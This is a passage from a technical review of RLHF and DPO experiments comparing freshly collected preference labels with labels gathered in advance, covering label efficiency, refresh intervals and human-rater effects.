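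1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and a DPO step trains the policy on that proxy label.
2. After a set number of these steps, D2PO selects a few of the recent pairs for gold labels. By default, it takes the pairs whose two scores are closest. (Random selection generally worked about as well.)
3. The gold labels update the reward model. They also update the policy, through another DPO step.
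4. D2PO discards the remaining pairs and begins the next round.

A round can collect very few fresh labels. On one task, D2PO collected two fresh gold labels for every 32 proxy-labeled pairs. Each round added only those two gold labels, so collecting 4,000 took 2,000 rounds.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on four artificial tasks with known rewards. They used small OPT models, with 1.3 billion parameters for the math task and 125 million for the others.

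| Task | What earns reward | Gold labels before training | Fresh gold labels | Proxy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Different nouns in a 50-token response | 1,600 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Word Collector | Words from a list of 30 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text that a larger model finds likelier than a smaller one does | 1,600 | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| Math Expressions | Correct steps in simplifying an expression | 1,600 | 2,000 | 32,000 |

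The experiments also included three alternatives, which together with D2PO correspond to the four arrangements in the first section's 12,000-label example. Two received all their gold labels in advance, between 2,600 and 5,600 depending on the task. One was ordinary DPO, and the other used a fixed reward model to label 64,000 new pairs. The third collected fresh labels on the same schedule as D2PO but trained the policy on them directly, without proxy labels.

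Both methods with fresh labels did much better than both methods without them. Singhal and colleagues then gave the offline methods 50,000 labels. With these, the fixed reward model did much better than ordinary DPO, reaching a reward of 33.2 on Unique Nouns compared with 12, but they report that the rewards were still lower than with fresh labels. On Word Collector, direct training with 5,600 labels, 4,000 of them fresh, reached about twice the reward of the best offline method with 50,000. This implies that it was at least 9 times as data-efficient.

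These tasks are unusually favorable to fresh labels. A language model rarely writes text with as many different nouns as possible, and the high-scoring responses that Singhal and colleagues print are strings of nouns with no grammar. Labels on ordinary text are little help with such responses, so in theory fresh labels should greatly reduce the number of labels needed. The offline arms had another disadvantage on Unique Nouns and Word Collector, because their pairs appear to come from UltraFeedback, which contains responses written by other models. The online and offline arms therefore differ in which models wrote the responses as well as in when the labels were collected.

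The advantage of D2PO over direct training on fresh labels was smaller and less consistent. D2PO reached a higher reward, or the same reward sooner, on three of the four tasks, but it had no clear advantage on math. Singhal and colleagues report that on Word Collector it needed 100 labels to reach a level that direct training reached with 300. The score they give for that level is above the task's maximum, so the numbers may belong to Unique Nouns. They also leave out the 1,600 labels that both methods started with. Including those brings the totals to 1,700 and 1,900, which reduces the gain from a factor of 3 to about 1.1. The factor of 3 is more relevant to a developer who already has the 1,600 labels, but not to one starting from nothing.

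Proxy labels probably help by giving the policy more varied pairs to train on. Direct training makes fewer updates than D2PO, so Singhal and colleagues tried to make up the difference by repeating each batch of gold labels. Four passes worked best on Word Collector, while 16 passes, which matched D2PO's number of updates, removed almost all of the gain.

### A fixed reward model can become useless

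Singhal and colleagues also measured how often reward models agreed with the true reward on pairs from the current policy. They trained one on 50,000 gold labels and then left it unchanged. Its accuracy generally fell as the policy improved, especially on Word Collector and math, and at times it was close to chance (50%). D2PO's reward model learned from far fewer labels, but its accuracy stayed above chance and in some cases improved.

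This is more direct evidence for fresh labels than the final rewards are, because it shows what problem fresh labels fix. Tang and colleagues' fixed preference models also lost accuracy as the policy changed, but not by this much. If the judge is no better than chance, generating more samples from the policy can't help.

A few fresh labels may be enough to restore some accuracy. In a small side experiment, Singhal and colleagues gave reward models five new labels from early in a D2PO run. Average accuracy on new pairs from the same stage rose from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns. DPO models used as judges didn't change with five labels and barely changed with 50. The researchers call these results initial and not conclusive.

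A separate judge also tended to be more reliable than the policy's own implicit reward. When Singhal and colleagues used the policy to label its own samples, training failed on Unique Nouns and math and went poorly on Word Collector. Self-labeling did best of all on Contrastive Distillation, where the reward is itself a difference between log-probabilities.

The benefit was less clear for realistic chat. Singhal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on UltraFeedback prompts. In one test, GPT-4 supplied 500 fresh labels for $60 per run. In the other, the gold labeler was Eurus, an open reward model, which supplied 3,000 labels. In both tests, D2PO earned more gold reward than the alternatives. In the Eurus test, updating the reward model improved its accuracy mainly early in training, and by less than on the artificial tasks.

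Results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, showed no strong or consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that their gold labelers reward different things from AlpacaEval. If so, the higher gold rewards aren't yet evidence of a better chatbot. Asghari and colleagues' design carries the same risk, because they didn't check their result with a second judge.

### Asking every question at the start

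Researchers noticed the problem with a fixed reward model years before they applied these methods to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, used it to train the policy, and kept collecting new comparisons from clips of the policy's latest behavior throughout training.

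In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout it. The robots received 700 labels under either schedule. The Atari players received about 5,000 in advance or 5,500 spread over training. A program produced these labels from the true reward, so they contained no human error. The researchers describe the results of collecting labels only at the beginning as poor. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes led to bizarre behavior. In Pong, some players learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely.

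A likely explanation is that the early clips came from untrained players, which often miss the ball and win few points, so comparisons of these clips show many lost points and few won ones. A player that never misses then has nothing left to learn from the predicted reward. Only new comparisons between its endless volleys and better play could correct the prediction.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback generally has to continue during training, but their normal schedule still put a substantial share of it at the start. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for behavior from an untrained policy, and the labeling rate fell as training went on. The reward model had to be reasonably good before the policy began optimizing it, and it had to adapt to new behavior later.

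This evidence applies only partly to language models. An untrained Atari player acts at random, but a language model can already write sensible answers when preference training starts. Its early responses cover good behavior much better, so collecting every label in advance should hurt performance less.

### Fresh labels from a weaker judge

Labeling more often doesn't help if the labels are bad enough. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary DPO on a fixed set of human labels with online DPO, in which a language model labeled two new responses from the current policy for every prompt in every batch. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeler was the large version.

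Human raters preferred the online policy. On summaries of forum posts, it won 64% of comparisons and lost 8%, with the rest tied. It won 59% and lost 20% on helpfulness, and won 60% and lost 4% on harmlessness.

The two arms used different numbers of labels. The online arm used 128 new labels per step and overtook offline DPO on summaries only after about 4,000 steps, or 512,000 labels. By then offline DPO had started to overfit, and its win rate had dropped sharply. The two arms also differed in who did the labeling, which turned out to be decisive.

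Guo and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment with smaller labelers, using Gemini Pro to judge the results.

| Labeler for online DPO | Online policy's win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS, same size as the policy | 35.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | 46.7% |
| PaLM 2-L | 82.1% |

With either of the smaller labelers, online DPO lost to offline DPO even though all its labels were fresh. Human raters saw a smaller difference, scoring the policy trained with the smallest labeler 3.41 out of 5 for quality on average, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO. Results also varied by task. On helpfulness, a larger PaLM 2-S policy trained with the smallest labeler beat offline DPO 59% of the time.

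Another experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to testing fresh labels themselves. They trained one policy with online DPO using a fixed reward model and another using fresh labels from PaLM 2-L. Gemini Pro preferred the first policy's responses to the second's less than 30% of the time. Both policies trained on their own current samples with the same loss, so the difference came from the source of the labels. This fits the evidence on fixed reward models, but PaLM 2-L labeled every pair for the second policy, so the experiment doesn't show how many gold labels it would take to keep the reward model accurate.

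### No gain at 100, a large one at 1,000

A study of protein models suggests that fresh collection also needs a minimum number of labels. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) used DPO to improve Boltz-2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. Their labeler, or oracle, gives each predicted structure a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the known one. A score above 0.5 indicates the same overall fold. In practice, an oracle might be a laboratory test or a simulation that takes days.

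The budget here is the number of structures scored. The offline arm generated them all at once, paired those above the median score with those below it, and trained until the model stopped improving. The online arm split the same number across several training passes, using the latest model to generate the structures for each pass.

The difference between the arms was negligible at 100 oracle calls but substantial at 500. At 1,000 calls, the online arm's average score was 0.708. The offline arm scored between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget, below the roughly 0.60 that the researchers got by generating structures from the original model and keeping the best tenth. The online arm did better with 500 calls than the offline arm did with 1,000, so its data-efficiency gain was more than 2.

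A lack of training doesn't explain why the offline arm did worse. At 1,000 calls, it ran for about 22 hours per attempt, compared with an hour and a half for the online arm. But the online arm reset its reference model to the current policy before each pass, which let it move further from the original model. This may explain some of its lead. The comparison also covers only one protein, calmodulin, and a structure predictor may respond differently from a language model.

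Theory would predict the lack of a gain at 100 calls if the first batch has to be large enough to improve the policy. Dividing 100 structures among several passes leaves few in each, and a model that has barely improved generates much the same structures as before.

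## What do experiments with human raters show?

Human raters have also preferred the output of models trained on fresh labels, though not on every task. The best evidence comes from two experiments, one at OpenAI in 2019 and one at Anthropic in 2022, in which people supplied the labels for both online and offline training. Fresh labels gave better results on summaries and open-ended chat, but made almost no difference when the task was to write more cheerful or more vivid prose. Neither experiment measured how many labels online training saved.

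### A new model for the crowdworkers every week

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn they picked the more helpful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The comparisons came in three stages.

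| Who wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 |
| Starting model, showing the best of several samples (usually 16) according to a reward model trained on the first stage | 52,000 |
| Policies trained with PPO, replaced about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 |

In the third stage, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from the best available policies, then trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together. They trained a new policy against that reward model and repeated the cycle. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

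Crowdworkers compared two finished models by chatting with both at once and choosing between their two responses at every turn. Bai and colleagues converted the results to Elo scores, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64% and a lead of 200 to 76%. The online models scored clearly higher than those trained without the third stage, but this first comparison was uneven. The online models had about 20% more data, PPO made four passes over each batch of their samples instead of one, and their reward model could process conversations twice as long.

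Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses and another on the same number of comparisons, with about 15,000 from each stage. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, for helpfulness only and with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. The researchers plot its lead at several points in training but don't give a number for it.

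Both policies practiced on their own samples against a fixed reward model, so the result can't come from PPO or from sampling alone. It must come from the comparisons or from something that changed along with them, and several things did:

- **The source of the responses.** Only a third of the mixed data came from newly trained policies. Another third came from the starting model with a filter, so better selection may explain part of the gain.
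- **The prompts.** Each policy trained on the prompts from its own comparisons, plus some written by a model. A prompt includes the conversation so far, so the second policy practiced continuing conversations with better assistants, which is closer to what the crowdworkers tested.
- **The raters.** The pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved. That would favor the later data.

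The prompts could matter a good deal. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained social chatbots at Meta and report in *CharacterFlywheel* that online training works better with prompts from conversations with a recent model.

The two datasets were the same size, but the one that included later stages took more labels to produce. The second-stage filter relied on a reward model trained on the whole first stage, and the third-stage policies had learned from whatever comparisons were available by then. A developer with only 44,000 labels would have had to build the filter from about 15,000 and the later policies from about 30,000. Nobody has run the experiment that way, but using fewer labels might make little difference. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data implies that cutting 44,000 comparisons to 15,000 lowers a reward model's accuracy by less than two percentage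 points.

### Equal label counts on four tasks

An earlier experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), did count every training label. It used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Paid labelers chose the best of four responses to a prompt, and each choice counted as one label.

In the offline arm, all the responses came from the starting model, and the reward model stayed fixed while PPO trained the policy. In the online arm, labelers kept judging the current policy's responses, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. Three quarters of the new labels were due by the halfway point of training.

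| Task | Labels per arm | Preferred online | Preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story vividly | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarize a Reddit post | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarize a news article | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Each figure covers 1,024 test prompts, with three labelers voting on each. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which doesn't match its results table.)

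With that many prompts, chance in the evaluation accounts for an error of only about 1.6 points. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels are unlikely to make a policy worse. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat runs with new human labels, and they warn that the online policy's three-point lead on news articles under ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, could be mostly noise. The raters' preference for online training is more convincing because it appears on both summarization tasks and is larger than the gap between the 30,000-label and 60,000-label policies.

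The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how many labels online collection saves. Ziegler and colleagues compared the 60,000-label online policy with the offline policy and with online policies trained on fewer labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, we can estimate a smaller online run's odds of beating the offline policy by multiplying its odds against the 60,000-label online policy by that policy's odds against the offline one.

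| Online labels | Win rate against 60,000 offline labels, Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 (predicted) | 32% | 68% |
| 30,000 (predicted) | 73% | 53% |
| 60,000 (measured) | 64% | 65% |

At 30,000 labels, the online policy would match or beat the offline one on both tasks, which suggests a data-efficiency gain of about twofold or more. This estimate is fragile because each row depends on a single training run and the numbers don't rise steadily with the label count. It is also well below the tenfold gain in simulation, which didn't come from fresh labels alone.

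Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the story tasks showed no gain because they need so little data. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well, so better labels had little room to help. Good coverage may also explain the result. A language model often writes a cheerful sentence by chance, so labels on its ordinary output already show what people want.

On summarization tasks, the online policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. On news articles, the trained policy opened its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, compared with about 10% for the starting model. Labels on the starting model's output would have included few examples of extensive copying, and so little evidence about when it works well.

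### Fresh labels can reinforce a shortcut

The copying also makes it less clear what the labelers' preference means. They preferred the online policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But they slightly preferred a copy of the source's first three sentences to the policy's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. They suspect that some labelers checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

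Copying made the summaries more truthful. When the researchers checked 30 examples from each dataset, they judged 26 of the online policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of the starting model's summaries on each dataset. They also found that the offline policy often made factual errors. So the online policy probably had an important advantage in accuracy, but it was also better adapted to the labelers' shortcut, and the same pool of labelers judged the result.

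A shortcut like this inflates the measured benefit of fresh labels. In each round, raters see more responses that exploit it, and training on their choices makes the reward model score it higher. An offline policy can learn the same shortcut only by extrapolating from weaker examples.

### Why OpenAI moved to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online collection was necessary for their best summaries, but they didn't want to run it the same way again. Labeling, reward-model training and policy training ran together, so a bug in one could stop everything, and the researchers had trouble testing one part alone. According to OpenAI's blog post about the work, the system typically needed labels back within about 30 minutes. Quality control was slower, so by the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers.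 The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after the training run had ended.

The offline labels came through the same fast system as the online ones, so poor label quality doesn't explain the online arm's advantage. If anything, slower collection with better checks might have helped the offline arm more, because all its labels could have been checked before training began, while the online arm would have had to pause training for the checks.

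As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a large batch, training on it with the reward model frozen, and then collecting another batch from the new policy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues adopted this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They call it the "offline setting", but they collected new labels in rounds, and later batches included summaries from newly trained policies. They also trained labelers carefully, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and monitored how often labelers agreed with researchers. On a test set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

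In "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", policies trained on human preferences did much better than models trained only to imitate human summaries. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. These results don't show how much the later rounds of data collection helped, because each batch mixed responses from several policies with no systematic plan, and there was no offline arm with the same number of comparisons (64,832).

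A test by Stiennon and colleagues shows why a fixed reward model eventually needs correcting. They trained policies to optimize an early reward model's scores with increasing strength. Human labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The test doesn't show how many new labels would have prevented the decline.

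### Two rounds with twice the data

Repeated rounds have also worked outside text. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained agents to follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated 3D house. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when the agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. The reward model learned to score the later of two moments higher if raters had put a positive mark between them, and the earlier one higher if the mark was negative.

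For tower-building instructions, the team collected 55,000 episodes from an agent trained by imitation and used the ratings to train a better agent. It then collected 66,000 episodes from that agent and trained again on both sets. The second agent improved on the first and scored higher than people did on the team's test for this task.

By then the reward model had learned from 121,000 episodes, more than twice as many as in the first round. The team had no control agent trained on 121,000 episodes from the original agent, so it could not tell whether the newer behavior mattered. It lists the effect of the amount of data as a question for further research.

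A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no trial that compared online and offline collection with equal numbers of human labels. Nie and colleagues come closest to realistic conditions, with 15 generations of chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long randomized user tests, seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement. But each test compared a model with its predecessor, and the data and training methods also changed between models. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) compared live labeling by 40 customer-support workers with an older offline process. The two processes also used different tools and sources of cases, so a better model wouldn't show that fresher responses caused the improvement.

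Such trials are rare partly because an online arm's labels are hard to reuse. Researchers can train ten offline policies on one dataset to see how much results vary, but ten full repeats of an online run require ten sets of labels because each policy generates its own responses. Repeating Ziegler and colleagues' 60,000-label run ten times would have taken 600,000 labels. The offline arm is also unattractive to companies because they would have to pay people to judge an old model's responses when they already have a better model.

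Lambert says a serious human-data effort costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and that many newer teams use AI feedback instead. Two recent studies of preference data also used AI feedback. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model as its judge to control the comparison and reduce costs, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used a preference model in place of expensive human labels.

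Controlled trials with human labelers are still possible. *onPanda* (2026) compared three annotation methods, rotating their order across groups so that no annotator labeled the same prompt with two methods. A trial comparing online and offline data could use a similar design, in which the same raters judge pairs from both arms during the same weeks without knowing which arm each pair came from. This would separate the effects of changes in the policy from those of changes in the raters.

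### How people differ from simulated raters

As a policy improves, its responses become harder for people to tell apart. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes more than a million human comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Over time, raters said much more often that one response was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. Similarly, Bai and colleagues' final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices on held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

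Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing an imitation model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. If one summary in each pair is truly better and people make mistakes independently, these rates imply that each person is right 89% of the time on the easier pairs and 77% on the harder ones. A label then provides 0.49 bits of information about which summary is better on an easier pair and 0.23 bits on a harder one, so about two labels on harder pairs provide as much information as one on an easier pair.

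Human raters become less decisive as the responses they compare get closer in quality, which reduces the benefit of fresh labels. Some simulations include this effect because their raters sample from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which approach 50% as scores converge. Christiano and colleagues' experiments used a program that always picks the higher-scoring response, which omits the effect and makes fresh labels look more useful than they would be with human raters. Fresh labels can still be worth collecting despite this loss. Bai and colleagues' mixed data gave better results even though much of it was harder to judge, presumably because the comparisons were more relevant to what the policy was going to write.

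Judgments of close pairs may also be discarded, so the label count can understate how many judgments raters made. Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker chose the weakest level of preference. If such answers become more common as the model improves, an online arm needs more judgments to obtain the same number of usable labels.

Ordinary random errors probably affect the data-efficiency gain less. If they are equally common in both arms, each arm needs more labels by roughly the same factor, so the gain stays about the same. They do mean that the first round needs more labels to be useful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers from raters reflect no real preference, particularly on complex questions about values. New labels on such questions may do little to improve a policy, however well its responses cover the possibilities.

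Unlike a fixed simulator, human raters can also change their standards. When Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers for scores from 1 to 10, the labelers adjusted their scores as the policy changed, which was one reason to prefer comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including comparisons between the imitation model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The labelers' preference stayed about constant.

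Drift in raters' standards could favor either online or offline data. Suppose raters start to dislike long answers halfway through a project. The offline policy has learned only their old standard, while the online policy has also learned from some labels that reflect the new one, so it has an advantage if the same raters judge the final test. But the online reward model is trained on early and late labels that contradict each other, which makes it less accurate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that shifts in the raters' own state may explain some of what researchers treat as random disagreement. Collecting more labels wouldn't average out a shift that affected most raters in the same week.

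Lasting differences in taste cause a related problem when each round has different raters, because the reward model can't easily separate the effect of new responses on choices from the effect of new raters. An offline dataset collected from one group avoids this problem, but the resulting policy may suit only that group.

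## How often do the samples need refreshing?

Samples can be somewhat out of date without doing much harm. In several experiments, policies trained on responses from a version up to 10 or even 100 updates old did about as well as policies trained on fresh responses at every update, and much better than policies trained on a single batch from the starting model. This matters when human raters are paid to label the samples, because each refresh requires another round of labeling. In most of these experiments, however, a reward model or an answer checker supplied the labels automatically.

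Suppose a developer trains directly on 12,000 labels, once each, in batches of 32. That makes 375 updates.

| Updates between refreshes | Labeling rounds | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|
| 375 | 1 | 12,000 |
| About 94 | 4 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 38 | 320 |
| 1 | 375 | 32 |

Bai and colleagues replaced their policies once a week. At one round a week, the rounds in the last row would take more than seven years. A reward model lets the developer refresh samples and labels on separate schedules. The policy can generate new responses at every update for the reward model to score, while raters label a new batch once a week.

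### Refreshing every 100 updates, every 10, or every one

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates passed before they copied the latest weights to the model generating the responses. For math, a program checked each final answer, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response per problem. For instruction following, they used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and an open reward model picked the best and worst responses.

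The table gives accuracy on two math tests and scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Refresh interval | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
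| Every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Every update, GRPO instead of DPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On math, refreshing every 100 updates was as good as refreshing every update, within a margin of error that covers variation in a trained model's answers but not between training runs. On chat, refreshing every 10 updates gave 93% of the gain over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but only 39% on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard shortfall nearly disappears with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, so it may not mean much.

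The chat runs are a cleaner test of refreshing samples than the math runs because DPO's reference model stayed fixed in all of them. On math, the offline run kept the starting model as the reference, while the other DPO runs updated the reference along with the model writing the responses. Those updates may account for some of their lead over the offline run, since online DPO tended to collapse into very short answers without them. The lead over offline training was larger on chat.

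Chat training also needed more frequent refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the samples every 100 updates was too unstable with their chat settings. The 1,000 prompts fill only about 31 batches, so the policy would have trained on all of them three times between refreshes. Even refreshing every 10 updates meant 150 refreshes over a run of 1,500 updates, far more rounds than anyone would organize with human raters.

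### How old is too old?

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how performance changes as samples age, up to 63 updates. They trained policies to summarize forum posts, using a fixed reward model, for 256 updates on batches of 512. Each policy generated enough samples for N batches, trained on those batches one after another, and then generated new samples. N ranged from 1, where every update used new samples, to 64, where the policy generated samples four times during the run.

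PPO's win rate was about the same at N = 1 and N = 2, then fell as N grew. But all the runs lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so older samples slowed the policy's progress along that curve without making the trade-off worse. PPO's clipping may contribute to the slowdown, because it discourages moving far from the policy that generated the samples.

Online DPO tolerated old samples better than the other losses Noukhovitch and colleagues tested. PPO did best with new samples at every update, but at N = 64 only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. Best-of-2, which imitates the better of two responses, also lost much of its performance. They suggest that DPO tolerates old samples because it contrasts a good response with a bad one.

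This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues, whose shuffled pairs worked well with Best-of-2 and poorly with the contrastive IPO loss. The two experiments mismatch samples and policy in different ways, though. Shuffled data includes responses from later, better policies, which are worth imitating. Samples that are merely old come from earlier policies, and imitating them can pull the policy back toward what it used to write. (A little shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiment either.)

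Larger policies lost less performance when trained on old samples. At 410 million parameters, online DPO with N = 16 or N = 32 fell well short of its best result, while at 2.8 billion even N = 64 came close. A larger reward model did not reduce this loss, but it let the policy reach the same win rate at a lower KL divergence.

Using samples that were one update old did not measurably hurt performance. Noukhovitch and colleagues had some processors generate the next batch while others trained on the previous one. With Llama 3.1 8B, this finished 38% sooner than alternating between the two, and the policies from both methods beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time. On grade-school math, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 52.6% of problems with the delay and 52.2% without it.

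In one experiment, making up to three updates on each batch raised the win rate that the two smaller models reached with a given number of samples, but it also increased their KL divergence. Reusing samples this way could also get more out of a fixed number of human labels, but the experiment used proxy labels, so it doesn't show how much more.

### Making older samples usable

More recent work tries to correct for staleness, mainly to save computing time. Lambert points out that one very long answer can delay a whole batch when training waits for every response, but that without waiting, it is hard to keep training stable while preserving the learning signal.

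A standard correction multiplies each old response's influence by an *importance weight*, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. These weights can become extreme. If every token of a 200-token response has become 2% more likely, the response's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. In a batch where the other 63 responses have weights of 1, that response dominates the update. Effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For this batch it is about 5, instead of 64.

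Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that when GRPO and the simpler method REINFORCE train on old samples, a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisy updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adjusts the baseline it compares rewards with. It kept training stable on math and general reasoning with samples 128 updates old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method built for old samples matched or beat GRPO on competition math and coding, with significantly better sample efficiency. How old the samples can be therefore depends on the training method, so the limits in the 2024 experiments aren't fixed properties of language models.

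### Two or three rounds

Two studies varied the number of rounds while holding the number of simulated gold labels fixed. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024; not the group that compared PPO and DPO) trained Gemma 2B on about 10,000 labels per task from a reward model. Its method, also called BPO, uses the policy that generated the current batch as DPO's reference model. With one round, the method is identical to offline DPO.

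| Method | Labeling rounds | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1 | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| BPO | 2 | 80.2% | 89.1% |
| DPO, fixed reference | Every update | 77.2% | 90.6% |
| BPO | Every update | 89.5% | 93.5% |

These are win rates against human-written text, scored by the same reward model that supplied the labels. "Every update" means 625 rounds for summaries and 150 for helpfulness. One extra round gave about half the total improvement on summaries and about 60% on helpfulness. Some of that came from the new reference model, so the gain from the second batch alone is unknown. With the reference fixed, going from one round to 625 added only 5 points on summaries. Updating the reference too added another 12.

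*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared offline DPO with a three-round iterative version, using a 3-billion-parameter policy and a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler. Offline DPO received all 77,000 labels before training, while the iterative version received 25,000 before training and 52,000 during it. For each new pair, the current policy wrote one response and the starting model wrote the other.

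| Method | Gold labels, in advance + fresh | Gold reward | GPT-4 score against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 + 0 | 2.15 | 50% |
| Multi-step RSO | 77,000 + 0 | 2.59 | 57% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 25,000 + 52,000 | 2.67 | 65% |

The GPT-4 scores count a tie as half a win and cover only 100 prompts. Most of the benefit of iterating in this study didn't require new gold labels. Multi-step RSO trains a reward model on the offline labels and uses it to select and label new samples in stages. It achieved 85% of iterative DPO's gain in gold reward, and the two performed almost equally on prompts from a different dataset.

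Each round of iterative DPO, including the third, gave a better balance of gold reward and KL divergence than the one before. But the average response also grew from 161 to 243 and then 263 tokens, and many reward models score long answers higher. Offline DPO's responses averaged 241 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain iterative DPO's final lead. In a larger test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Xiong and colleagues needed two rounds to overtake offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

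*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) also used three rounds, with Llama 3 8B. In each round, the policy generated 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on public preference data picked the best and worst. The final policy scored 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO and 10.2% for the starting model. The main results cover only the final policy, so they don't show how much each round added.

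The choice of reward model mattered even more than iterating. When Dong and colleagues labeled with the reward model Xiong and colleagues had used, instead of their own, the iterated policy scored 20.7%, below the offline DPO baseline. They also found that continuing from the previous round's policy, instead of retraining from the starting model, halved the training time with no visible loss in performance.

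Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report the clearest sign that gains flatten over repeated rounds, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting simulated gold labels on 1,000 prompts and training a new reward model in each round. For most versions of the method, gains shrank after the third round, and the policy could still exploit the reward model slightly after the fourth. But the labels accumulated, so the second round doubled the total while the fourth increased it by only a third. Gains would probably shrink even if fresh samples remained just as useful.

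### From free labels to a human budget

Lanchantin et al. and Noukhovitch et al. show how fresh samples must be when scoring them takes no human effort, but not how to divide a fixed number of human labels among rounds. More rounds mean fewer labels in each, and with 320 human labels per round, a policy trained only on the latest batch could fit noise from disagreements among raters. An answer checker for math produces far less of this noise.

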